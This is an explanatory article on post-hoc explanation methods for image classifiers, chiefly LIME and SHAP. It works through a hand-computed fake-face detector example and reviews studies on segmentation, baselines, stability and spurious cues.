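# LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and other post-hoc explanation methods for image classifiers

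## How convolutional classifiers work and what a post-hoc explanation is

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of categories, such as "horse" and "car", or "real face" and "fake face". A common design is the convolutional network, a neural network that scans the picture with small learned filters, layer by layer, to produce these scores. Post-hoc explanation methods are applied to a classifier after it has been trained, and mark the parts of a picture that a particular prediction depended on. Widely used examples are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). They usually display the result as a heatmap, a layer of colour over the original picture.

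These methods are in demand because test accuracy measures how often a classifier is right but does not show what it relied on. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a system that recognised boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright watermark. The watermark is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Such a classifier does well on test pictures from the same collection but fails on a horse without a watermark or a sailing boat on a trailer.

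### From pixels to a class score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers of learned weights. Researchers still use it. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), for example, preferred it to three other networks for finding star clusters in a neighbouring galaxy. He, Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The software subtracts the average over the training images from each photograph, which then enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers.

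The first layer holds 64 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels across all three colours. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid of responses is a feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer produces 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 cells. The network then sets negative values to zero and pools each map by sliding a 3 by 3 window over it and keeping only the largest value inside the window at each position. Pooling shrinks the maps to 56 by 56.

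Later layers apply filters to feature maps as the first layer did to pixels. Each filter combines the maps from the previous layer, so it can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. Across the layers, the patterns progress roughly from edges to textures to parts such as an ear or a wheel. As the maps shrink from 56 cells a side to 28, 14 and then 7, their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Each cell in the last 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, although its value depends on a much wider area.

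ResNet-50 then averages each of the 2,048 final maps into a single number. This step discards positions, so Grad-CAM and its relatives usually work from the layer just before it. For each class, the last layer multiplies the 2,048 averages by that class's weights and adds up the products. The sum is the class score, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes, so the 1,000 probabilities add up to 1.

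Anyone who runs an explanation method has to choose whether to explain a class's logit or its probability. Suppose there are only two classes, with logits of 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If a change to the image raises the second logit to 2, the first class's probability falls to 0.50, although its logit has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares the two directly. Its logit maps for similar classes, such as dog breeds, look very much alike, while its probability maps for the same classes differ.

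*Score-CAM* (2019) reports an example where probabilities worked better than logits. In a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for "cat" highlighted both animals when built on logits but separated them when built on probabilities. A logit map shows the evidence for a class alone, while a probability map shows what favours that class over the others, so comparisons that mix the two are hard to interpret.

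### Attributions, gradients, superpixels and baselines

An attribution is a number that a method assigns to a pixel or region for its contribution to a class score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines a heatmap as the full set of these numbers, one for each pixel, which software can draw as an image. Many authors call this a saliency map. Each heatmap is for one class, and a user can ask for the heatmap of a class other than the correct one. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this for tracing the cause of a misclassification. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes attribution to parts of the input from data attribution, which looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction.

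One way to obtain attributions is to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes when a pixel or a feature-map value changes slightly. In a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every picture. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one picture. Simonyan and colleagues computed the weights of that local approximation for all pixels with a single backward pass through the network. Samek and his co-authors caution that the gradient shows which small changes to a picture would raise or lower its car score, not which parts of the picture already count as evidence for a car.

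Perturbation methods instead hide part of the picture, run the classifier again and compare scores. Hiding a single pixel seldom changes anything, so many methods work with superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels treated as one unit. In a typical setup, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) requests 32 segments from SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and position, and uses the same segments for both LIME and a version of SHAP.

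When an explanation method hides part of an image, it replaces that part with a baseline, which may be grey, black, a blur or generated content. Some gradient methods also need a baseline as a starting image. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients between a baseline and the real image. There is no standard choice of baseline. *Playing the network backward* (2026) starts Integrated Gradients from a black image, while *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* starts it from zeros in normalised input, which represent the average colour rather than black if normalisation subtracts that average. Two heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore differ because they were made with different baselines.

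### After training, and one prediction at a time

A post-hoc method explains a classifier after it has been trained, without changing it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, contrasts this with transparency, where a person understands the mechanism itself, for instance because the model is small enough to work through by hand. A post-hoc explanation can be informative without that understanding. Lipton compares it to the way people usefully explain their decisions even though nobody can read those decisions from their brains. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar distinction between how a model functions and how it behaved. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), post-hoc methods are attractive in practice because researchers can keep a high-performing black-box model and still recover some account of its reasoning.

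In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. Her argument concerns explanations that are themselves simplified models of the original. If such an explanation matched the original everywhere, it would be equivalent to the original, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no basis for trusting it.

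The argument applies most directly to LIME, which fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. It applies less to a gradient, which is an exact property of the network rather than an imitation of it. But a gradient still captures only a small part of a long computation. Rudin also objects that knowing which part of the picture matters doesn't tell us what the network does with that part, and this objection applies to gradients too.

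The methods are also local, meaning they explain one prediction rather than the whole model. Samek and his co-authors illustrate the difference with bicycles. On average over many pictures, the important features of a bicycle may be its wheels and handlebar. In a picture where both are hidden, that average doesn't help explain the prediction. The classifier may have relied on the frame or a cyclist instead, which a local explanation can show.

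A few heatmaps, however, reveal little about how a classifier behaves in general. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection, and missed a fault in their own neural network. They found it only when they grouped heatmaps by similarity across the whole dataset. For some pictures of aeroplanes, the network relied on the padding, the strips that software adds at the borders to make a picture square. Aeroplane photographs tend to have plain blue sky at the edges, and the padding reproduced it.

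### What the score depended on, where the object is, and whether the prediction is right

An attribution shows only what the class score depended on. People who look at a heatmap easily confuse this with where the object is in the picture or whether the prediction is right.

Gradient heatmaps have been confused with maps of object location since they were introduced. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to coincide with the object, and they entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which asked for a box around each object. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained only on class labels. They applied colour-based segmentation instead of using the raw maps directly, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. The evidence for a class often overlaps with the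 object enough to help locate it, but treating the two as the same can be misleading.

A heatmap can locate an object without explaining its classification. For example, a heatmap that covers the whole of a handwritten "3" locates it perfectly but explains little, since an "8" or a "9" shares many of the same strokes. Samek and colleagues point out that much of what distinguishes the "3" is the gap on its left side, where there is no ink. Context can matter too, as water did for the boats. Researchers therefore measure two properties separately. Localisation is how well a heatmap overlaps a region that people marked as relevant, and faithfulness is how well the attributions match what the classifier's output depends on. A heatmap that highlights the watermark on a horse picture may be entirely faithful but have a localisation score close to zero.

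Whether a prediction is correct is also separate from what the classifier based it on. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced the watermark problem in a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL VOC data carried a source tag, and on these the classifier's heatmap centred on the tag in the lower left corner. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" weakened significantly. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network they had fine-tuned on the same data relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when they removed the tag. Both classifiers labelled tagged horse pictures correctly, so checking their answers on those pictures would not have revealed the difference.

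A heatmap that sits on the object may also accompany a wrong label. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. She argues that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for several classes could be identical even if the model were always wrong. She criticises publishing maps for the correct class alone, which hides the similarity. A reader can guard against this by asking for the map of the runner-up class.

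A heatmap can still help someone judge correctness if they bring outside knowledge to it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that labelled a picture "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. It labelled eight of ten test pictures correctly. An explanation can reveal that the classifier relies on snow, but a person has to supply the fact that huskies also stand in snow and conclude that the classifier will fail on those pictures.

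### Four families of methods and an example

Surrogate and Shapley methods, such as LIME and SHAP, run the classifier on many copies of the picture with different regions hidden and use the scores to calculate each region's contribution. Activation-map methods, such as Grad-CAM, combine the feature maps of a late convolutional layer into one coarse map for a class. Gradient and propagation methods work backwards through the network from the class score to the pixels. Masking methods cover parts of the picture with a sliding patch, random patterns or a fitted mask and record how the score changes.

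The boundaries between these families are partly a matter of convention. *SAP-ViT* (2026) groups Grad-CAM with the gradient methods because it uses gradients, and LIME and SHAP with the masking methods because they hide regions of the image. LIME, SHAP and most masking methods need only black-box access, which means submitting images and reading the scores, while Grad-CAM and the gradient methods need white-box access to the network's layers and gradients.

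A small invented example makes it possible to compare the families by hand. Imagine a detector for fake faces that divides every picture into three regions: the mouth (m), the jawline (j) and the background (b). Each variable is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if grey covers it. The detector's score for "fake", already converted to a probability, is

score = 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.4j + 0.2mj

With three regions there are eight possible pictures.

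| Mouth (m) | Jawline (j) | Background (b) | Score for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The background never changes the score. The 0.1 in the top row is the detector's score for a fully grey picture, and a different baseline, such as a blur, could produce a different table. The table is also not enough to answer the other two questions. The jawline would still contribute the most to the score if a forger had replaced only the mouth, and the detector would still return 0.9 if the face were genuine.

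Such a table is too large to write out for a real picture. With 32 superpixels, it would have more than four billion rows, so practical methods sample the rows or avoid the table.

The last term of the formula, 0.2mj, is an interaction, which counts only when the mouth and jawline are both visible. Starting from the grey picture, the mouth alone adds 0.2 and the jawline alone adds 0.4, but together they add 0.8. The mouth therefore contributes 0.2 while grey covers the jawline and 0.4 once the jawline is visible, so any method that reports one number for the mouth needs a rule for handling the difference.

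## Explaining an image with LIME

LIME fits a plain weighted sum to the classifier's scores for many partly hidden copies of the picture and uses the weights as the explanation. This is how it handles interactions, such as the one between the mouth and the jawline.

### The procedure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set out the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For an image it has six steps:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels.
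2. Make copies of the picture, each with a random subset of the superpixels hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that copies with little hidden count more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which superpixels are visible, using only a limited number of them.
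6. Show the superpixels with the largest weights on the original picture.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes several differences between the 2016 paper and the software most people use. In the paper, hidden superpixels turn grey, and the number that stay visible varies widely from copy to copy. By default, the software makes 1,000 copies, hides each superpixel in a copy with probability 1/2, and fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. It also keeps every superpixel in the linear model and fits the weights by ridge regression, which shrinks them slightly toward zero.

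LIME is a local method, but most of the copies in its neighbourhood have about half their superpixels hidden, because the software hides each one with the toss of a fair coin. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 superpixels in a typical photograph. With 60 tosses, nearly every copy has between 20 and 40 superpixels hidden, so the software hardly ever tests the picture with only one or two regions missing.

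### The objective and the loss

*Why Should I Trust You?* defines the explanation of a picture x as the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

Here f gives the classifier's probability for one class, and G is the family of simple models from which g is chosen, in this case linear models. L measures how poorly g approximates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For images, Ω is infinite if g uses more than K superpixels, which rules such models out.

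The loss L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy is represented both as an image z, which goes into the classifier, and as a list z′ of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible. The linear model takes only z′ as input. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly as more of the image is hidden.

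Finding the best K superpixels is too slow, so the paper uses an approximation. It first selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful superpixels to exactly zero, and then refits the weights of those K by least squares.

### The fake-face detector, fitted by hand

The invented detector has only three regions, so LIME can use all eight copies and needs no sampling. Suppose that each hidden region halves a copy's weight. This is the exponential kernel above if D² is the number of hidden regions and σ is about 1.2. The best-fitting linear model is then

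g = 0.011 + 0.333m + 0.533j + 0b

| Mouth (m) | Jawline (j) | Background (b) | Weight | Detector's score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.344 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.344 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.544 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.878 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.878 |

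The mouth adds 0.4 when the jawline is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. Copies with a visible jawline carry two thirds of the total weight, so LIME gives the mouth (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.333. The same calculation gives 0.533 for the jawline. The background correctly gets zero.

The linear model predicts 0.878 for the full picture, although the detector returns 0.9. More samples cannot remove this error, because no weighted sum can reproduce the interaction. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model reproduces. The error is small in this example, where the weighted R² is 0.98, but real classifiers on real pictures often give far lower values. *Why Should I Trust You?* states that a classifier may be so non-linear, even close to one picture, that no faithful linear explanation exists, and suggests estimating the fit on the copies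 and showing it to the user.

### The settings, and how a bad choice shows

**Segmentation algorithm.** The software's default is quickshift, which, like SLIC, groups pixels by colour and position without identifying objects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, found such algorithms unacceptable for partly covered objects, noisy images and patterns such as zebra stripes. Users can see the fault by drawing the superpixel borders over the image before running anything else. One region may contain pieces of two objects, or a single object may be split across several regions. LIMEcraft lets the user outline the important areas by hand and then subdivides them.

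Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much the choice of regions matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared ordinary superpixels with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. For each type of region, they repeated LIME with fresh random copies and computed the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the regions in the same order.

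| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² of the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

The text boxes also exposed a spurious cue that an analyst looking only at the SLIC maps would have missed. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that reveals their type. In a check of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 because the superpixels had merged it with the blank paper around it.

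**Number of regions.** Part of the advantage in the table comes from having fewer regions. The 4 × 4 grid has only 16 and gives the most repeatable maps, but its cells are too large to separate a code from the text beside it. With finer grids, agreement between runs fell below that of SLIC. Using more regions can also split a feature across several superpixels, which lowers the weight of each. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if a detector needs a shape that spans p superpixels, each receives a weight of about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. A shape within one superpixel gives it a weight of 1, while a shape spread over four gives each about 1/8, even if one of them contains only a sliver of it.

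**Replacement colour.** If the replacement colour resembles the region it hides, the image barely changes and the region's weight falls to about zero, however important the region is. The default fills each hidden region with its own average colour, so a patch of uniform colour looks the same as before. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tests eight replacement colours on a photograph of a plaster, including black, the average of the whole image and the average of the neighbouring superpixels. The plaster did not rank first with any of them. A simple check is to look at some of the copies to see whether the hidden object is still recognisable, then repeat the run with a second colour.

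**Kernel width.** The software measures closeness by an angle-based distance that depends only on how many regions are hidden. At the default width, a copy with half of its regions hidden counts about half as much as the original. In the three-region example, giving all copies equal weight changes the fit to 0.05 + 0.3m + 0.5j, which predicts 0.85 for the full picture instead of 0.878. If the kernel is too wide, the linear model fits the heavily masked copies at the expense of the original picture, and the gap between its prediction and the real probability grows. A very narrow kernel leaves too few copies with any influence. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the effect of width for tabular data, where LIME samples differently, in *Explaining the Explainer*. There, a width close to zero reduces the surrogate to a constant, and some parameter choices make important features disappear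 from the explanation. A ranking that changes after a modest change of width is not very reliable.

**Number of copies.** Too few copies also produce maps that change with the random seed. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, ran LIME five times per picture with 500 copies each and got different heatmaps for the same prediction. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that agreement rose with it, but more slowly when there were more regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's mathematical guarantee also requires more copies when there are more regions, but the number grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, which is far too conservative for choosing how many to use. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. One can instead run LIME several times with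 different seeds and add copies until the top regions stop changing.

**Number of regions shown.** The usual display highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights, while the 2016 paper used K = 10 for its photographs. The cutoff can look decisive even when the sixth region scored almost as high as the fifth, and showing only positive weights leaves out the regions that counted against the class. A feature spread over several superpixels may also be left out, for the reason given above. Printing the sorted weights next to the picture reveals the first two problems.

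### What LIME computes when the number of copies is large

Garreau and Mardaoui asked what remains once sampling noise is gone. They proved that with enough copies LIME's weights settle around a fixed set of values, the limit explanation, and derived a formula for it. For a very wide kernel the formula is short:

weight of region j = 2 × (average score when j is visible − average score over all copies)

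In the fake-face example, the average score is 0.6 when the mouth is visible and 0.45 overall, so the mouth's weight is 0.3, as in the equal-weight fit above.

The limit explanation is also additive. If a classifier is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. If the classifier is linear in the pixels, a region's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between its original value and its replacement. A LIME weight therefore reflects both how sensitive the classifier is to a region and how much the replacement changed that region.

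Garreau and Mardaoui used the linear case to connect LIME with integrated gradients. For a deep network, the gradient averaged along a path from the replacement image to the original can replace the linear model's coefficients. Summing the integrated gradients within each superpixel should then give roughly LIME's weights. They tested this on 1,000 images per model by comparing the top five superpixels from each method. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either. For four small networks trained on 32 by 32 pixel images, the overlap ranged from 0.99 for a network with one layer down to 0.71 for one with twelve. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, so the lists typically shared two or three superpixels out of five.

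Random lists would score about 0.05, so the two methods clearly respond to something in common. On large networks, though, neither is a good substitute for the other. The similarity disappears for classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests, because the gradient is zero everywhere but LIME still works.

### Cues that hiding regions cannot reveal

LIME cannot express some explanations, whatever its settings. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can represent it. The same is true of blur, lighting or compression.

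LIME can identify the right region without showing whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. LIMEcraft addresses this by letting the user edit a region and run the classifier again. Hryniewska and colleagues tried it on a skin-lesion classifier with an accuracy of 64.6%. For one image, the classifier gave a probability of 54.8% to melanocytic nevus, a common mole. After they changed the lesion's colour, it gave 99.8% to a benign keratosis-like lesion, though a heatmap centred on the lesion would have looked reasonable for both predictions.

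### Filling hidden regions with generated content

Pictures with grey patches look unlike the photographs a classifier learned from. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 greyed copies of 200 pictures and found that the classifier assigned about a fifth of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. When the classifier gives most copies a near-zero probability for the real class regardless of which parts are hidden, the weights LIME fits are largely noise.

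LIME-G fills the hidden superpixels with an inpainting network, which generates content that suits the surroundings. In a test of whether this removes an object, the bird was erased from 1,000 photographs. A classifier still named the bird correctly in 26.4% of cases after blurring, 13.3% after greying and 8.9% after inpainting. Random noise lowered the rate to 4.4% but looks less natural.

The effect on the explanations was modest. When Agarwal and Nguyen used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate fell from 28.05% with LIME to 26.55% with LIME-G. In a deletion test, which blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how fast the class probability falls, the score improved from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better). A third measure showed no clear difference. They also reported that LIME-G's heatmaps varied less between random seeds.

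Lindl and colleagues repeated the idea with a newer inpainting network, LaMa, in a method called LILI. They noticed that superpixels often leave a thin fringe of an object uncovered, and a good inpainting network can rebuild the object from that fringe. In one picture, LaMa restored three rose hips that it was supposed to remove. LILI therefore widens each hidden region by a few pixels. To compare LILI with LIME, they cropped 100 photographs to the regions each method highlighted and scored the crops, giving lower (better) scores for smaller areas and higher class probabilities. LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63, a difference roughly equivalent to a crop 17% smaller at the same probability. This gain is small compared with the variation between pictures.

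LIME was the most stable method, however. Over ten runs per picture, agreement on the top ten regions was 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. This contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's claim that infilling makes the maps more stable, though the set-ups differ. Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with grey patches and used 500 copies, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with the average-colour default and reimplemented LIME-G with widened regions. Lindl and colleagues suspect that infilling adds variation because what the network paints into a region depends on which other regions are missing. Infilling also takes two to three times as long. It is worth trying when the plain copies look absurd or leave the object recognisable, but the evidence doesn't support using it to make the maps more stable.

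### Better regions and steadier weights

Many papers have proposed fixes for LIME's weaknesses. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that cite the original and grouped the proposed improvements by the weakness they address: explanations that are not specific to the picture, poor surrogate fit, output that is hard to read, instability and slow computation. For images, the largest measured gains come from changing the regions into which LIME divides the picture.

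Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) introduced DSEG-LIME in *Beyond Pixels* and later revised it. The method takes its regions from Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline whatever is in a picture, so a guitar tends to be one region instead of several fragments. They compared it with four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 ImageNet pictures, adjusting each to give a similar number of regions. Removing the highlighted regions changed the classifier's answer in 72 pictures with DSEG-LIME, against 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. The advantage nearly disappeared in the reverse test, which keeps only the highlighted regions. The answer stayed the same in 77 pictures with DSEG-LIME, against 74 with SLIC and 79 with the watershed algorithm. SLIC even did better on a test that removes regions one at a time, when both used the plain LIME fit.

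The 87 people who rated the maps gave DSEG-LIME 4.16 out of 5 and the best conventional algorithm 3.25, but people may well like maps that follow object outlines whether or not the classifier relies on those outlines. DSEG-LIME also discards segments smaller than 500 pixels and assigns the gap to a neighbouring region, so it could hide a spurious cue such as a small watermark, as SLIC did with the identification codes.

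Other variants keep the same regions but change the sampling or the fit. SLIME estimates how many copies are needed for a stable result, GLIME draws the copies from a different distribution, and BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression. Knab and colleagues ran all three alongside plain LIME, with 256 copies and about 21 regions per picture. Over 16 repeated runs, the weights varied by 0.010 to 0.012 on average, whichever variant and segmentation they used. However, they ran BayLIME without its prior knowledge, and with so few regions there was little instability to remove. The variants may still help on pictures with a hundred superpixels.

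## Explaining an image with SHAP

LIME's linear model predicts 0.878 for the full picture of the face, although the detector returns 0.9. SHAP has no such gap because its values for the regions add up exactly to the difference between the class score for the full picture and the class score for the baseline, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It divides this difference using a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can share what they earn together. SHAP treats the regions as the players and the class score as their joint earnings.

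### The Shapley value and its properties

If the regions of the grey picture are uncovered one at a time, each changes the score by an amount that can depend on which regions are already visible. A region's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

The three regions of the fake-face example can be added in six orders. The mouth adds 0.2 in the three orders where it comes before the jawline and 0.4 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The jawline adds 0.4 if it comes before the mouth and 0.6 if it comes after, which gives 0.5. The background always adds 0. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the model's score with all three regions present (0.9) and its score with none (0.1).

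For M regions, the Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over all sets S of the other regions

Here v(S) is the class score when only the regions in S are visible, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S appear before region i. For the mouth, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only the background or only the jawline, and 1/3 when S contains both.

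The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values sum to the score of the full picture minus the score of the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two regions that always add the same amount get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a region that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a classifier's score is the sum of two other scores, each region's value is the sum of its values for those two.

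Additivity is the hardest of the four properties to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and a less innocuous assumption than symmetry and dummy. Without it, one could split the total equally among all regions that ever change the score. The mouth and jawline would then get 0.4 each, and the other three properties would still hold.

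Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and reached the same formula from a different set of properties. The most important is consistency, which means that if a classifier changes so that a region adds at least as much as before in every combination, the region's value must not fall.

### The same face with another baseline

Suppose the software now blurs hidden regions instead of greying them, and the detector finds blurred faces fairly suspicious. Its scores might follow a different formula:

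score = 0.4 + 0.1m + 0.3j + 0.1mj

The full picture still scores 0.9, because nothing in it is hidden. Depending on the order, the mouth now adds 0.1 or 0.2, and the jawline adds 0.3 or 0.4.

| | Grey baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Score with everything hidden | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mouth | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Jawline | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Background | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the full picture | 0.9 | 0.9 |

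Both sets of values are correct. The mouth's 0.3 is its share of the rise from a grey picture to this face, and its 0.15 is its share of the rise from a blurred one. A SHAP value is always relative to a baseline, so it has no definite meaning if the baseline isn't reported. The jawline has a higher value than the mouth with both baselines here, but a third baseline could reverse the order. If the formula with that baseline were 0.4 + 0.3m + 0.1j + 0.1mj, the mouth would get 0.35 and the jawline 0.15.

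Lundberg and Lee set v(S) to the average score over all inputs that agree with the visible part, so the starting point is the classifier's average prediction rather than its score on a fixed baseline. The average over matching inputs is rarely available for photographs, so they offer two simplifications, which fill the hidden part either with values drawn independently of the visible part or once with average values. Most image software hides regions in one fixed way, as in the table.

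### Kernel SHAP and its relation to LIME

The formula requires the score of every possible copy, and a real picture has far too many. Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression like LIME's gives the same values if it uses the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, weights a copy z′ with |z′| visible regions by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| regions out of M. For the full picture and the empty picture the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The linear model then has to match the classifier exactly at both ends. Kernel SHAP also drops LIME's penalty on complicated models.

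With three regions, each of the six partly hidden copies gets a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is

g = 0.1 + 0.3m + 0.5j + 0b

This linear model correctly returns 0.1 for the grey picture and 0.9 for the full one, but it is still wrong for partly hidden copies. For example, with the mouth visible and the jawline hidden, it predicts 0.4, while the detector returns 0.3. LIME's fit spreads the error over all eight copies, whereas SHAP confines it to the partly hidden ones. An exact sum is therefore not evidence that the linear model describes the detector well.

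Kernel SHAP and LIME both hide random sets of regions and fit a weighted sum to the scores by least squares, so both depend on the segmentation and the replacement colour. They differ in how much each copy of the picture counts in the fit. LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the picture is hidden, whereas Kernel SHAP's are symmetric, so a copy with one region visible counts as much as a copy with one region hidden. With 32 superpixels, Kernel SHAP gives the 32 copies that hide a single region about eight times the combined weight of the 601 million copies that hide exactly half.

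LIME and Shapley values can differ when a classifier's response depends on several regions together. If the classifier responds only when all four parts of a shape are visible, LIME with a wide kernel gives each part about 1/8, as Garreau and Mardaoui proved. The Shapley value gives each part 1/4, so the four add up to the whole effect. For interactions between only two regions, the two methods give the same values, which is why LIME with equal weights also gave the mouth 0.3 and the jawline 0.5, although its intercept was wrong.

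Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. It needed fewer model runs than methods that sample each input's contribution separately. They also tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using 50,000 samples per picture. They hid the 20% of pixels that each method selected for turning an "8" into a "3". The network's output shifted further when the pixels came from methods closer to the exact Shapley values. The test covered only 20 small pictures of digits, and 50,000 runs per photograph would be impractical for most users.

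### The versions of SHAP for images

SHAP is a family of methods that aim at Shapley values by different shortcuts.

| Version | Access | Main approximation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Black-box | Tries a sample of the possible copies | One value per superpixel |
| Partition explainer | Black-box | Reveals regions only in blocks from a fixed hierarchy | One value per block, spread evenly over its pixels |
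| Gradient SHAP | White-box | Uses gradients between baseline and picture instead of hiding regions | One value per pixel and colour |
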